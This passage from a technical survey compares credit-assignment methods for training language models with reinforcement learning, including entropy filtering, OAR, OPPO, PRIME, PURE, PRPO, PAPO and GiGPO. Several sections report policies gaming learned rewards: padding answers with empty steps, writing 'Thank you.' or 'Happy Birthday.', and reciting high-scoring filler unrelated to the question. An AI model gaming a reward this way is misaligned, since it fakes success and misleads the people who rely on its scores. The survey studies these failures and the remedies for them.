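$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

These weights add no reward, but the two-line proof does not cover them because they are not baselines. A weight that depends only on the prefix makes the model learn faster at some positions than at others, without reversing the average direction of the update at any of them. A weight that also depends on the chosen token, or on later text, can introduce bias. For example, if a choice has no effect on the result but the expected reward at that point is above the baseline, the update will still favour whichever token usually gets the higher weight.

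The weights are also never negative, so every token in a failed answer gets either blame or nothing. In the earlier example of the dropped minus sign, good weights would reduce the blame on the 5,999 sound tokens but could not give them positive credit.

### A surprising token that decides nothing

Suppose a question asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 10. The model opens with "Since", "The", "We" or "First", each with a probability of 25%, and the choice doesn't affect whether it succeeds. It then writes the radius as 10 with a probability of 90%, and always fails, or as 5 with a probability of 10%, and always succeeds. After writing 10, it is nearly certain to give the area as 100π.

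The table compares three tokens from a wrong answer. The advantage is the value that resampling, the reference measure, would give with enough continuations. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were at each token's position.

| Token | Probability | Entropy | Advantage | Effect on the final answer if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" | 25% | 1.39 | 0 | None |
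| Radius "10" | 90% | 0.33 | −0.1 | Probably small, as 100π is still in the text |
| Area "100π" | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | 0 | Probably large |

Only the radius matters, but weighting by entropy favours the opening word, and weighting by influence on the final answer favours the area. In a group of eight with one correct answer, a filter that keeps only high-entropy tokens would give the correct answer's opening word a credit of +2.65 and its radius zero. Over many groups, the opening word's credit would average to zero, and the model would never learn to halve the diameter.

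### Training only on high-entropy tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of about a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

The entropy at each position is summed over every possible next token v. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "since", which the researchers interpret as points where the reasoning can branch. They therefore trained with DAPO but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

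Training on only the selected 20% of tokens raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, 3.0 points at 14 billion and 0.5 at 8 billion. Training on only the other 80% did much worse. Answers became 24% longer for the 32-billion-parameter model and 61% longer for the 14-billion-parameter one, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The researchers attribute the gain to the filter keeping the model exploring, which would help even if many of the selected tokens did not affect the outcome.

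Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later added the 20% rule to GRPO in *Which Tokens Matter?* and measured average accuracy on AIME and AMC problems. Accuracy with the rule was 0.5 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.7 lower at 3 billion and 0.8 higher at 7 billion, with one run per setting. These results fit the original trend, in which the benefit grew with model size, but the study did not test the sizes at which the large gains appeared.

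Lv and colleagues' own filter compares the chosen token's log-probability with the entropy at its position. It drops predictable tokens and also extremely unlikely ones, which can destabilize training. The filter beat GRPO by 2.1 to 3.3 points on three models, but each model used a different cutoff, which was the best of the three tried on the same benchmarks. With any single cutoff, the gain fell below 1 point for at least one model.

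The evidence that high-entropy tokens are forks in the reasoning is mixed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly terms such as "sqrt" and "times" or formatting symbols. Words that change the direction of the reasoning, such as "But" and "Wait", were common among the least probable tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) did link entropy to outcomes. High-entropy tokens were more common in failed answers than in correct ones, while low-entropy tokens had almost the same distribution in both. This does not show that high-entropy tokens caused the failures, because a model that has already gone wrong will also be unsure.

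### Traces that weight by position

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, try to get the benefits of GAE without a value model. GAE's total update stays the same if each change in the predicted score passes back to the earlier tokens, with a share that shrinks by λ at every step. Reinforcement learning calls this fading record of past actions an eligibility trace:

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} \lambda^{l}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l})$$

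This identity is exact, but computing δ requires a value model. GRPO-λ replaces every δ with the rollout's GRPO advantage, which is the same at every token. Ignoring clipping, a token with n tokens left to the end, counting itself, then has the weight

$$w = 1 + \lambda + \ldots + \lambda^{n-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^{n}}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.99, the weight is 1 for the last token, 63 for a token 100 places from the end, and 99 for one 500 places from the end. The traces are built from token probabilities, but the weight depends only on position, so a token gets no extra weight for being decisive.

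Across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO-λ beat GRPO by 1.2 to 5.8 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks. The paper's headline gain of 30–40% refers to reward during training. GRPO-λ's weights fall to 1 at the last token, but a variant whose weights rise from 1 at the first token did about as well, which suggests that the gain does not come from putting credit in the right place. In a long answer, both versions give most tokens a weight near 100, and the researchers note that their gradients are larger than GRPO's, so larger updates may explain part of the gain. The trained models also moved further from the original model, which the researchers list as a loss of stability.

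### Influence on the final answer

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, tie the weight to the result. Their method, OAR, replaces one token at a time with a blank padding symbol, leaves the rest of the answer in place, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change:

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, P_{\text{final}}^{(t)}\right)$$

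P_final is the distribution over the final answer given the full text, and P_final^(t) is the same distribution with token t blanked out. D_KL, the KL divergence between them, is zero when they are identical. The method rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 within each answer. It then lowers the weight of tokens that score below a threshold, raises the weight of those above it, and adjusts all the weights to average 1.

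Blanking each token in turn takes one extra pass through the model for each token in the answer. A faster version adds slight noise to the tokens' internal representations and uses one backward pass to estimate how sensitive the final answer is to each token. Training time per token is 1.4 times that of GRPO with the faster version and 4.2 times with the full version, even when the full version's passes run in parallel.

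| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR, cheap version | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, full version | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks. For the two larger models, they include the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Random weights did no better than GRPO, so uneven credit alone does not help. OAR beat the entropy bonus by only 0.3 to 1.6 points.

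The researchers also tested whether OAR finds decisive tokens. In correct answers, they replaced each token with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and checked whether the answer became wrong. Both versions of OAR ranked more of these tokens near the top than entropy did. The test uses one continuation per token, so it misses a token whose replacement lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 if that continuation happens to succeed.

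OAR measures each token's influence on the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. It can overrate a late restatement of the result and underrate the early error behind it, as in the circle example. It is also sensitive to its threshold. The lower-compute version beat GRPO on MATH-500 by 2.3 points at a threshold of 0.3, but scored 1.6 points lower than GRPO at 0.7, which concentrates credit on fewer tokens. Raising some tokens' weights without lowering any others made training unstable.

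### A running estimate of success

OPPO, from Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimates the value of each prefix by comparing how likely a token is when the model can see the correct answer with how likely it is otherwise. The evidence from token t is

$$e_t = \log \hat{\pi}(y_t \mid s_t, \text{answer}) - \log \hat{\pi}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π̂ is the model that scores the tokens, either the policy itself or a stronger one. A token that becomes more likely when the answer is visible counts as evidence of success. OPPO adds the evidence to the log-odds of success, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and uses the change in the estimated success rate as credit:

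$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + e_t, \qquad A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \approx V_t(1-V_t)\,e_t$$

The starting estimate is the group's success rate, pulled slightly toward one half. For the circle question, with one success in eight, it is 0.2. Suppose that seeing the correct area lowers the probability of a radius of 10 from 90% to 30%. The estimate then falls from 0.2 to 0.08, giving a credit of −0.12, close to the true −0.1. If the estimate had already been 0.01, the same evidence would have lowered it by only 0.007, because it was already close to zero.

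Bayes' rule compares a token's probability in successful attempts with its probability in failed ones, but OPPO uses the token's ordinary probability instead of its probability in failed attempts, which understates the evidence when success is already likely. The sign of the evidence is also unreliable, so OPPO keeps only the size of each credit and takes the sign from the rollout's outcome. In a failed answer, a good idea that raised the estimated chance of success by 0.1 therefore gets as much blame as a mistake that lowered it by 0.1.

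With Qwen3-4B, OPPO raised the AIME 2024 score from GRPO's 46.4% to 49.5% with the policy itself as the scorer, and to 51.3% with a 32-billion-parameter scorer. Using the evidence without the running estimate and its safeguards gave 46.5%, about the same as GRPO. Letting the evidence set the sign gave 43.0%. On MATH-500 answers of more than 1,024 tokens, OPPO scored 62.8% and GRPO 52.0%, though the two models may have written long answers to different problems. Another table in the paper lists GRPO's AIME score as 26.7% instead of 46.4%. OPPO leads in both tables, but the discrepancy makes the size of its gain uncertain.

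### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation uses the same comparison more directly. The policy generates a rollout, and a copy of the model scores its tokens given extra information, such as the correct answer or feedback on the attempt. At every token, training moves the policy's probabilities toward those of the informed copy. For the token the policy sampled, the update is the policy gradient with e_t as its credit.

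This differs from assigning credit for an outcome, because the targets do not have to add up to the final score. A correct rollout can receive negative credit at most of its tokens, and a failed one can receive positive credit. The policy learns to imitate the informed copy, which is a different objective from succeeding at the task. The copy may also favour tokens that fit the answer without helping to derive it. When Li, Miao and colleagues used the evidence to set the sign, as pure self-distillation does, reward rose fastest at first but declined after about step 150, while the evidence values became extreme.

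Their paper also compares GRPO with a version of SDPO that takes its sign from the outcome. SDPO is a self-distillation method that Jonas Hübotter and co-authors introduced in 2026. SDPO's largest gain on a full benchmark was 3.0 points, on AMC 2023 with the small model Phi-4-mini. With Qwen3-4B, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 points. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, so they may not show SDPO at its best.

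### Reducing noise without guessing importance

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, leave the question of which tokens mattered alone and choose a better baseline. A rollout adds more noise to the update when its gradient is large, so the baseline should fit those rollouts most closely. At position t, the method replaces GRPO's plain average with a weighted one:

$$\hat{B}_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}, \qquad W_{i,t} = \sum_{j \le t}\Big(1 - 2\,\pi(y_{i,j}) + \sum_v \pi_{i,j}(v)^2\Big)$$

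R_i is the final score of rollout i. The term in brackets approximates the squared size of the gradient at one token, using only probabilities the model has already computed. It is near 0 for a token the model gave a probability near 1, and close to 2 for a very surprising token.

Suppose one rollout of four succeeds and has a W of 30, while the three failures have a W of 10 each. Weighting by W raises the baseline from 0.25 to 0.5, so the success's credit drops from +0.75 to +0.5 and each failure's from −0.25 to −0.5. The W-weighted sum of squared credits falls by 20%.

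If the averages were exact, the expected update would not change. In practice, the baseline includes the rollout's own score and weight, which adds a bias that shrinks as the group grows. The credit varies along a rollout because the baseline does, but this variation comes from noise, not from the effect of any particular token.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the peak AIME 2025 score was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO, whose training later collapsed. Groups of four did about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens in total, or 68% fewer when the model could run Python code. The saving depends on the task's difficulty, because groups in which every response fails still produce no update. At a 20% success rate, these make up 41% of groups of four but fewer than 0.1% of groups of 32.

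## Training a step scorer and paying for its verdicts

When an answer fails, token weights can only reduce the penalty on its correct early steps. A step scorer, or process reward model (PRM), can give those steps positive credit. It takes the question and a partial answer and scores the latest step. Training rewards the policy with these scores, either in addition to the outcome reward or instead of it.

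### Where the step labels come from

A step is usually a line or a paragraph. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two meanings of a step's label. It can mean whether the step is correct in itself, or how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer from there. These can differ. For example, a true but irrelevant remark brings the solution no closer, and a wrong guess can help if checking it rules out a bad approach.

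Labels of correctness come mostly from people. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and co-authors at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome feedback, using the school-level word problems of GSM8K. In one test, a model wrote 96 answers to each question and a scorer picked the best. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, replacing a scorer of whole answers with a step scorer barely changed how often the chosen answer was wrong (14.8% versus 14.1%), but reduced errors in the intermediate steps from 4.4% to 3.5%.

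In 2023, Hunter Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI made a similar comparison on competition problems and found a wider gap. Choosing among 1,860 answers per question, their step scorer picked a correct answer for 78.2% of questions and their whole-answer scorer for 72.4%. They published their human step labels as the PRM800K dataset.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used that dataset to build a scorer in the usual way. They replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with one that outputs a single number. They first trained only this layer to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, then trained the whole model at a much lower learning rate.

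Resampling can replace the human labellers. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and co-authors introduced in 2023, samples several continuations from the end of each step. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer, and a "soft" label is the share that do. The soft label is the same quantity that VinePPO measures, but for the model that wrote the continuations. A scorer trained on these labels still reflects that model after the policy has changed.

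Both labels are noisy. If a model recovers from a blunder 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 57% of cases, and the hard label will then mark the blunder as a good step. The soft label can be too low on difficult questions, where a weak model may fail even after a good step. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that resampled labels are often worse than human ones, and that keeping only the labels on which several methods agree improves their quality.

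Resampling also takes a lot of computation. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, one question needs 80 extra answers. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) put the computation at 38.8 times that of training a scorer on whole answers.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

The same paper shows how to get step scores without any step labels. It trains a language model π_φ, which starts as a copy of a reference model π_ref, and defines the score of a whole answer y as

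$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each token's share serves as its score:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

A token scores above zero if the model trained to prefer right answers finds it more likely than the reference model does.

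Adding up the scores of the first t tokens gives a number q_t, which behaves like a value for that prefix:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

The average is over the reference model's continuations. The term inside it equals π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), so the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel. The probabilities π_φ gives to all continuations sum to one, which leaves only the ratio for the prefix.

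The exponential gives high scores far more weight than an ordinary average would. In the ideal case, right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.05, the paper's setting, a prefix from which the reference model succeeds half the time has a q of 0.97, and one from which it succeeds 10% of the time has a q of 0.88. A step that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10% lowers q by 0.08, while a step that cuts it from 10% to zero lowers q by 0.88. In theory, at least, these scores are much better at detecting steps that make success impossible than steps that only make it less likely.

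Even so, the scorer was better at choosing among finished answers than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, and training it further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this scorer into a training method called PRIME. The policy, the scorer and the reference all start as the same model, so at first every token scores zero. Each round then runs as follows:

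1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a checker gives each answer its outcome reward.
2. A filter drops questions that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer computes a score for every token of the remaining answers.
4. The scorer trains on the same answers, using only the checker's results as labels.
5. Each token's credit is the sum of the token scores from that point to the end, plus the outcome reward. Both parts are measured against the average for the other answers to the question.
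6. The policy takes a clipped update, as in PPO.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, with and without the token scores. Over 240 rounds, its average on seven benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with outcome reward only. PRIME needed 40% as many rounds to reach the same outcome reward in training, hence the paper's headline figure of a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. Each round took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without it, so PRIME reached that reward about twice as fast.

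The speed-up is less clear on held-out problems. PRIME reached 36.8% after 80 rounds, a third as many as the baseline needed, but was still at 36.5% after 160. The gain also depends on the underlying algorithm. Adding the scores to GRPO raised the average by only 1.7 points, and adding them to PPO raised it by 3.6, with one run each.

PRIME was also much faster than resampling with VinePPO. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 rounds took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO, and the two reached about the same accuracy (18.8% and 18.4%).

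Updating the scorer during training was important. Cui and colleagues also tried training a scorer on 500,000 extra answers beforehand and then freezing it. At first it was highly accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. The scorer that learned from scratch during training improved throughout and produced a better policy.

### Padding and the worst step

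Most step scorers give every step a score between 0 and 1, and the standard formula in reinforcement learning adds up the rewards. Suppose an answer has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the last being a mistake. If the policy adds four empty steps, such as restatements of the question, and each scores 0.8, the totals change as follows:

| How the scores combine | Four steps | With four empty steps added |
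|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum more than doubles although the answer is no better. Averaging removes most of the incentive to add empty steps, but some remains because those steps score above the average. Only the minimum stays the same. PRIME also uses sums, but its token scores add up to the score of the whole answer, and a token to which both models assign the same probability scores zero.

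Cheng and colleagues argue that training should use the minimum, because people who use step scorers to choose among answers already judge each answer by its worst step. Their method, PURE, gives step t the credit

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where r_1 to r_n are the step scores and w is the worst step. In practice, PURE leaves the training code alone and rescales each score before the usual summing:

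$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With T at 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. In the padding example, the rescaled scores sum to 0.20 before padding and 0.21 after.

The scorer in PURE gives incorrect steps negative scores, which makes the difference between the two kinds of credit easier to see. Here the third of four steps is a mistake. The credits are before subtracting a baseline:

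| Step | Score | Credit from summing | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summing the scores makes the first two steps of a wrong answer more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. In the training runs, steps that contained only thinking about the problem scored higher than steps that attempted a solution, so the policy learned to write thinking steps instead of solving the problem. Both runs that summed the scores, one of them with outcome rewards added, collapsed at update 25. By update 80, their average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

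The minimum kept training stable for at least 200 updates. Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards on about 8,000 problems: the outcome alone, step scores alone, and step scores plus the outcome on a tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Untrained | Outcome only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
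| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to match the outcome-only run on MATH-500. The mixed reward did best and used about 800 reference answers instead of 8,000, which would be useful where reference answers are scarce. The size of its lead is less certain because, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of the 5.0-point lead come from one 40-problem benchmark, AMC 2023.

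The table also gives each run's best checkpoint, which makes the runs that used step scores alone look better than they were, because all of them eventually went wrong. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, the outcome reward fell sharply at update 270 while the step scores kept rising. The policy had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that nothing followed. Taking the minimum removes the reason to add steps, but the policy can still gain by omitting them. In the padding example, an answer that stops before its faulty fourth step has a minimum of 0.9. A real outcome reward on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

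The baseline caused another failure. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the average step score once for every remaining step. The total subtracted therefore depended on the number of steps, which the policy controls, so it was not a true baseline. The policy learned to write its whole answer as one very long step.

### When a step reward leaves the goal unchanged

The 1999 result by Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell shows which step rewards are safe to add, and its proof is short. Let Φ(s) be any score of the state, here the prompt plus the answer so far. Pay each step the change in that score:

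$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an answer of T steps, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If Φ is always zero for the finished answer, the total is −Φ(s_1). This total depends only on the prompt, so it changes the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The method is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential.

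Padding does not change the total reward under this rule. If the four scores from the padding example are used as potentials and the prompt has a potential of 0.5, the step rewards are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.7. The policy receives another −0.2 when the answer ends, for a total of −0.5. If four empty steps are added before the end and lift the potential from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy gains 0.6 but loses 0.8 at the end instead of 0.2, so the total is still −0.5.

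The shaping rewards from step t onward sum to −Φ(s_t), which depends only on the prefix. So when credit counts all later rewards in full, potential-based shaping is the same as subtracting a baseline, and the policy cannot learn anything from it that it would not learn from the outcome reward.

Most process rewards do not meet the condition:

| Process reward | Does it leave the best policy unchanged? |
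|---|---|
| Sum or average of step scores | No, the total depends on the steps |
| Minimum step score (PURE) | No, the policy maximizes its worst step's score |
| Change between neighbouring step scores | Only if every finished answer has the same final potential |
| PRIME's token scores | No, the total is the scorer's verdict on the whole answer |
| PRIME's running total as a baseline | Yes |

Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, with q as the potential. Its step rewards are changes in q, but q ends at r_φ(y), which differs between answers, instead of returning to zero. PRIME thus adds a second, learned outcome score to the checker's. This does little harm while the two scores match, and retraining the scorer in every round helps keep them matched. Where they differ, the policy can gain reward by producing answers that the scorer rates highly.

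One PRIME experiment separates the two parts. The average score was 36.0% with the raw outcome reward and no baseline, 35.8% with an ordinary value model as the baseline, and 36.6% with q, which meets the condition, as the baseline. Using the token scores as rewards gave 37.8%. This last version differs from the q baseline only by the term r_φ(y), which changes the objective, so about two thirds of the gain over the raw outcome reward came from that term. These are single runs with small differences, but they suggest that locating credit contributes less to PRIME's advantage than its token-level scores imply.

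### Comparisons from 2026

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, ran the most direct test of what step-level credit adds, because they compared four rewards on the same models and data. Their own method cuts each answer at five points where the model was most uncertain, and a ready-made 7-billion-parameter scorer rates each segment. A token's credit is

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{r_{\text{seg}} - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \mathrm{mean}(R)\big)$$

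where r_seg is the score of its segment and R is the answer's outcome reward. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome plus the average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

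Adding the average step score accounts for 2.8 of the 3.2 points the smaller model gained and 1.2 of the 2.2 points the larger model gained. That average is one number for the whole answer, so every token still gets the same credit. Assigning the scores to the right segments added the remaining 0.4 and 1.0 points, or two and five questions out of 500.

Placement mattered more on harder problems. Ding and colleagues measured the share of AIME 2024 problems that the larger model solved at least once, averaged over limits of 8 to 128 attempts. The average step score reduced this share from GRPO's 53.3% to 38.0%, while PURE reached 57.3% and PRPO 56.7%. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two points means little, but a drop of 15 points is probably real.

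PRPO is also fragile. Cutting the answers at evenly spaced points, instead of where the model is uncertain, reduced the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.4% to 29.8%, and cutting them at random reduced it to 2.4%. When Ding and colleagues trained the larger model on step scores alone, its answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores on early steps make the opening less likely, so the policy stops reaching the good steps later on.

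Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, compared reward designs across more models, with a scorer that works differently. A 20-billion-parameter judge reads the whole solution and rates its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1, so the score separates good reasoning from bad without saying which step was at fault. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and measured accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

- With the outcome reward only, accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%. By the end, 69% of the training answers had zero advantage, up from about 40%, as more and more groups became uniform.
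- With the judge's rating only, accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The answers then grew longer and longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the average rating reached its maximum of 1. The policy had learned to recite high-scoring filler unrelated to the question.
- Multiplying the outcome by the rating prevented the collapse, but the peak was only 46.7%.
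- PAPO reached 51.3%. It computes the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome, then a second advantage that compares ratings among the correct answers only, and adds the two.

PAPO did better than its baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five model configurations and six benchmarks. Wrong answers get no reward from the judge, which removes the cause of collapse, and groups in which every answer is correct still produce an update.

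But in PAPO, the judge's rating can outweigh correctness. If seven of eight answers are correct, and the judge rates six of those 1 and the other 0.5, the answer rated 0.5 gets +0.38 for being correct and −2.45 for its rating, a total of −2.07. The wrong answer gets −2.65, which is not much worse.

### DeepSeek-R1's objections

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since human labels do not scale and automatic ones are unreliable. And a policy will learn to exploit a learned scorer, so developers must keep retraining the scorer, which takes compute and complicates training. Cui and colleagues listed nearly the same obstacles a few weeks later and designed PRIME to remove them.

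PRIME avoids the problem of defining a step by scoring individual tokens. Methods that score larger pieces still face this problem, as PRPO's results with evenly spaced cuts show.

Getting step labels is no longer the main problem, at least for tasks with a checkable answer, because PRIME's scorer needs only outcomes. Some methods don't need reference answers either. *ScalePRM* (2025) generates step labels by having models check solutions repeatedly, then trains a scorer on them. Its successful runs used the scorer's output as the reward. Directly rewarding agreement with the majority of 16 solutions worked at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Labels that are easy to get may still be inaccurate. Zhang argues that a step scorer's output is only a stand-in for credit until someone checks it against actual continuations.

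The third objection still holds for a fixed scorer used alone. Cheng, Ding, Tan and their colleagues all saw such training collapse, in three different ways. Developers now know two remedies, keeping some real outcome reward and retraining the scorer on fresh rollouts. Retraining took 151 of the 680 seconds in each PRIME round. In PRPO's tests, a ready-made scorer ran on eight additional GPUs and raised the time per update from 47 to 81 seconds.

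DeepSeek judged overall that the benefit of a step scorer did not justify the computation at large scale. These comparisons don't test that judgment, because the largest model trained both with and without a step scorer has 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. In their survey, Liu and colleagues still consider it an open question whether reinforcement learning needs step scorers. They cite a theoretical analysis which found that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels if the training data covers enough of the possible answers.

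## Crediting turns in a multi-step agent from its final result

A step scorer works best when each step is right or wrong on its own, like a line of algebra. An agent's turns can rarely be judged in isolation. For example, whether a search query was good depends on what the search engine returns and what the agent does next. Several methods therefore use the final result to infer which turns produced it, usually by comparing rollouts that passed through similar situations.

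### What makes an agent's turns hard to credit

Zhang lists obstacles that mostly don't arise when a model writes a single answer, including hidden state. A coding agent sees a file only after opening it, and a web agent never sees what the server has stored about its session. A turn that looks bad in hindsight may have been a poor decision, a sensible decision made without the necessary information, or a reasonable attempt to get that information. Most methods judge turns by their outcomes and do not separate these cases.

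Live environments are difficult to rewind, and the turns also differ in kind. In one rollout, an agent may make a plan, pick a tool, write the tool's input, message a user, recover from an error and format its output. GRPO gives all these turns the same credit, even though picking the wrong tool can ruin the attempt and clumsy formatting usually does no harm. Only a few turns tend to decide the result, and it is often unclear which ones until the rollout ends.

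### When the log cannot settle the credit

Hidden state can also leave credit undetermined, as on the website with two buttons. Zhang's proof behind that example is short. A hidden mode Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logged text before the action is always the same, the action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. Write R¹ for the reward that action 1 would have earned and R⁰ for the reward that action 0 would have earned. Two different worlds fit these facts:

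| Hidden mode | Logged action | Logged reward | World A: R¹, R⁰ | World B: R¹, R⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Average of R¹ − R⁰ | | | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both worlds produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether action 1 is better or worse than action 0.

The proof needs the action to depend on the hidden mode without the logged text revealing that mode. An agent that chooses only from its transcript cannot do this, because any randomness in its choices is independent of the mode once the transcript is fixed. So if many rollouts shared the same complete transcript up to some turn, comparing their results would give the right credit on average. The credit can be wrong when the log omits something the agent saw, for example because the software dropped screenshots or cut long tool outputs, or when a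 method compares turns whose transcripts differ. Long transcripts almost never match exactly, so in practice the methods have to compare situations that are only similar.

### Comparing turns taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compare turns at the moments when several rollouts reached the same state and acted differently. Their method, GiGPO, has the agent attempt a task eight times from the same starting point. The software then finds every state, such as a web page or a room, that occurs more than once in the group, and computes

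$$A^{\text{step}}_t = R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R \text{ over all turns taken from that state}), \qquad A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + A^{\text{step}}_t$$

R_t is the rollout's final score, usually discounted by 5% for each turn still to come.

Suppose five of the eight rollouts reach the same page of an online shop. Two run a new search and succeed. The other three go back to the previous page and fail. Ignoring the discount, the mean score at that page is 0.4, so each new search gets a step advantage of +0.6 and each step back gets −0.4. GiGPO can make this comparison even when the rollouts reached the page by different routes, whereas GRPO's own credit separates choices only while the rollouts still share an identical opening. GiGPO needs no extra rollouts, and the bookkeeping adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

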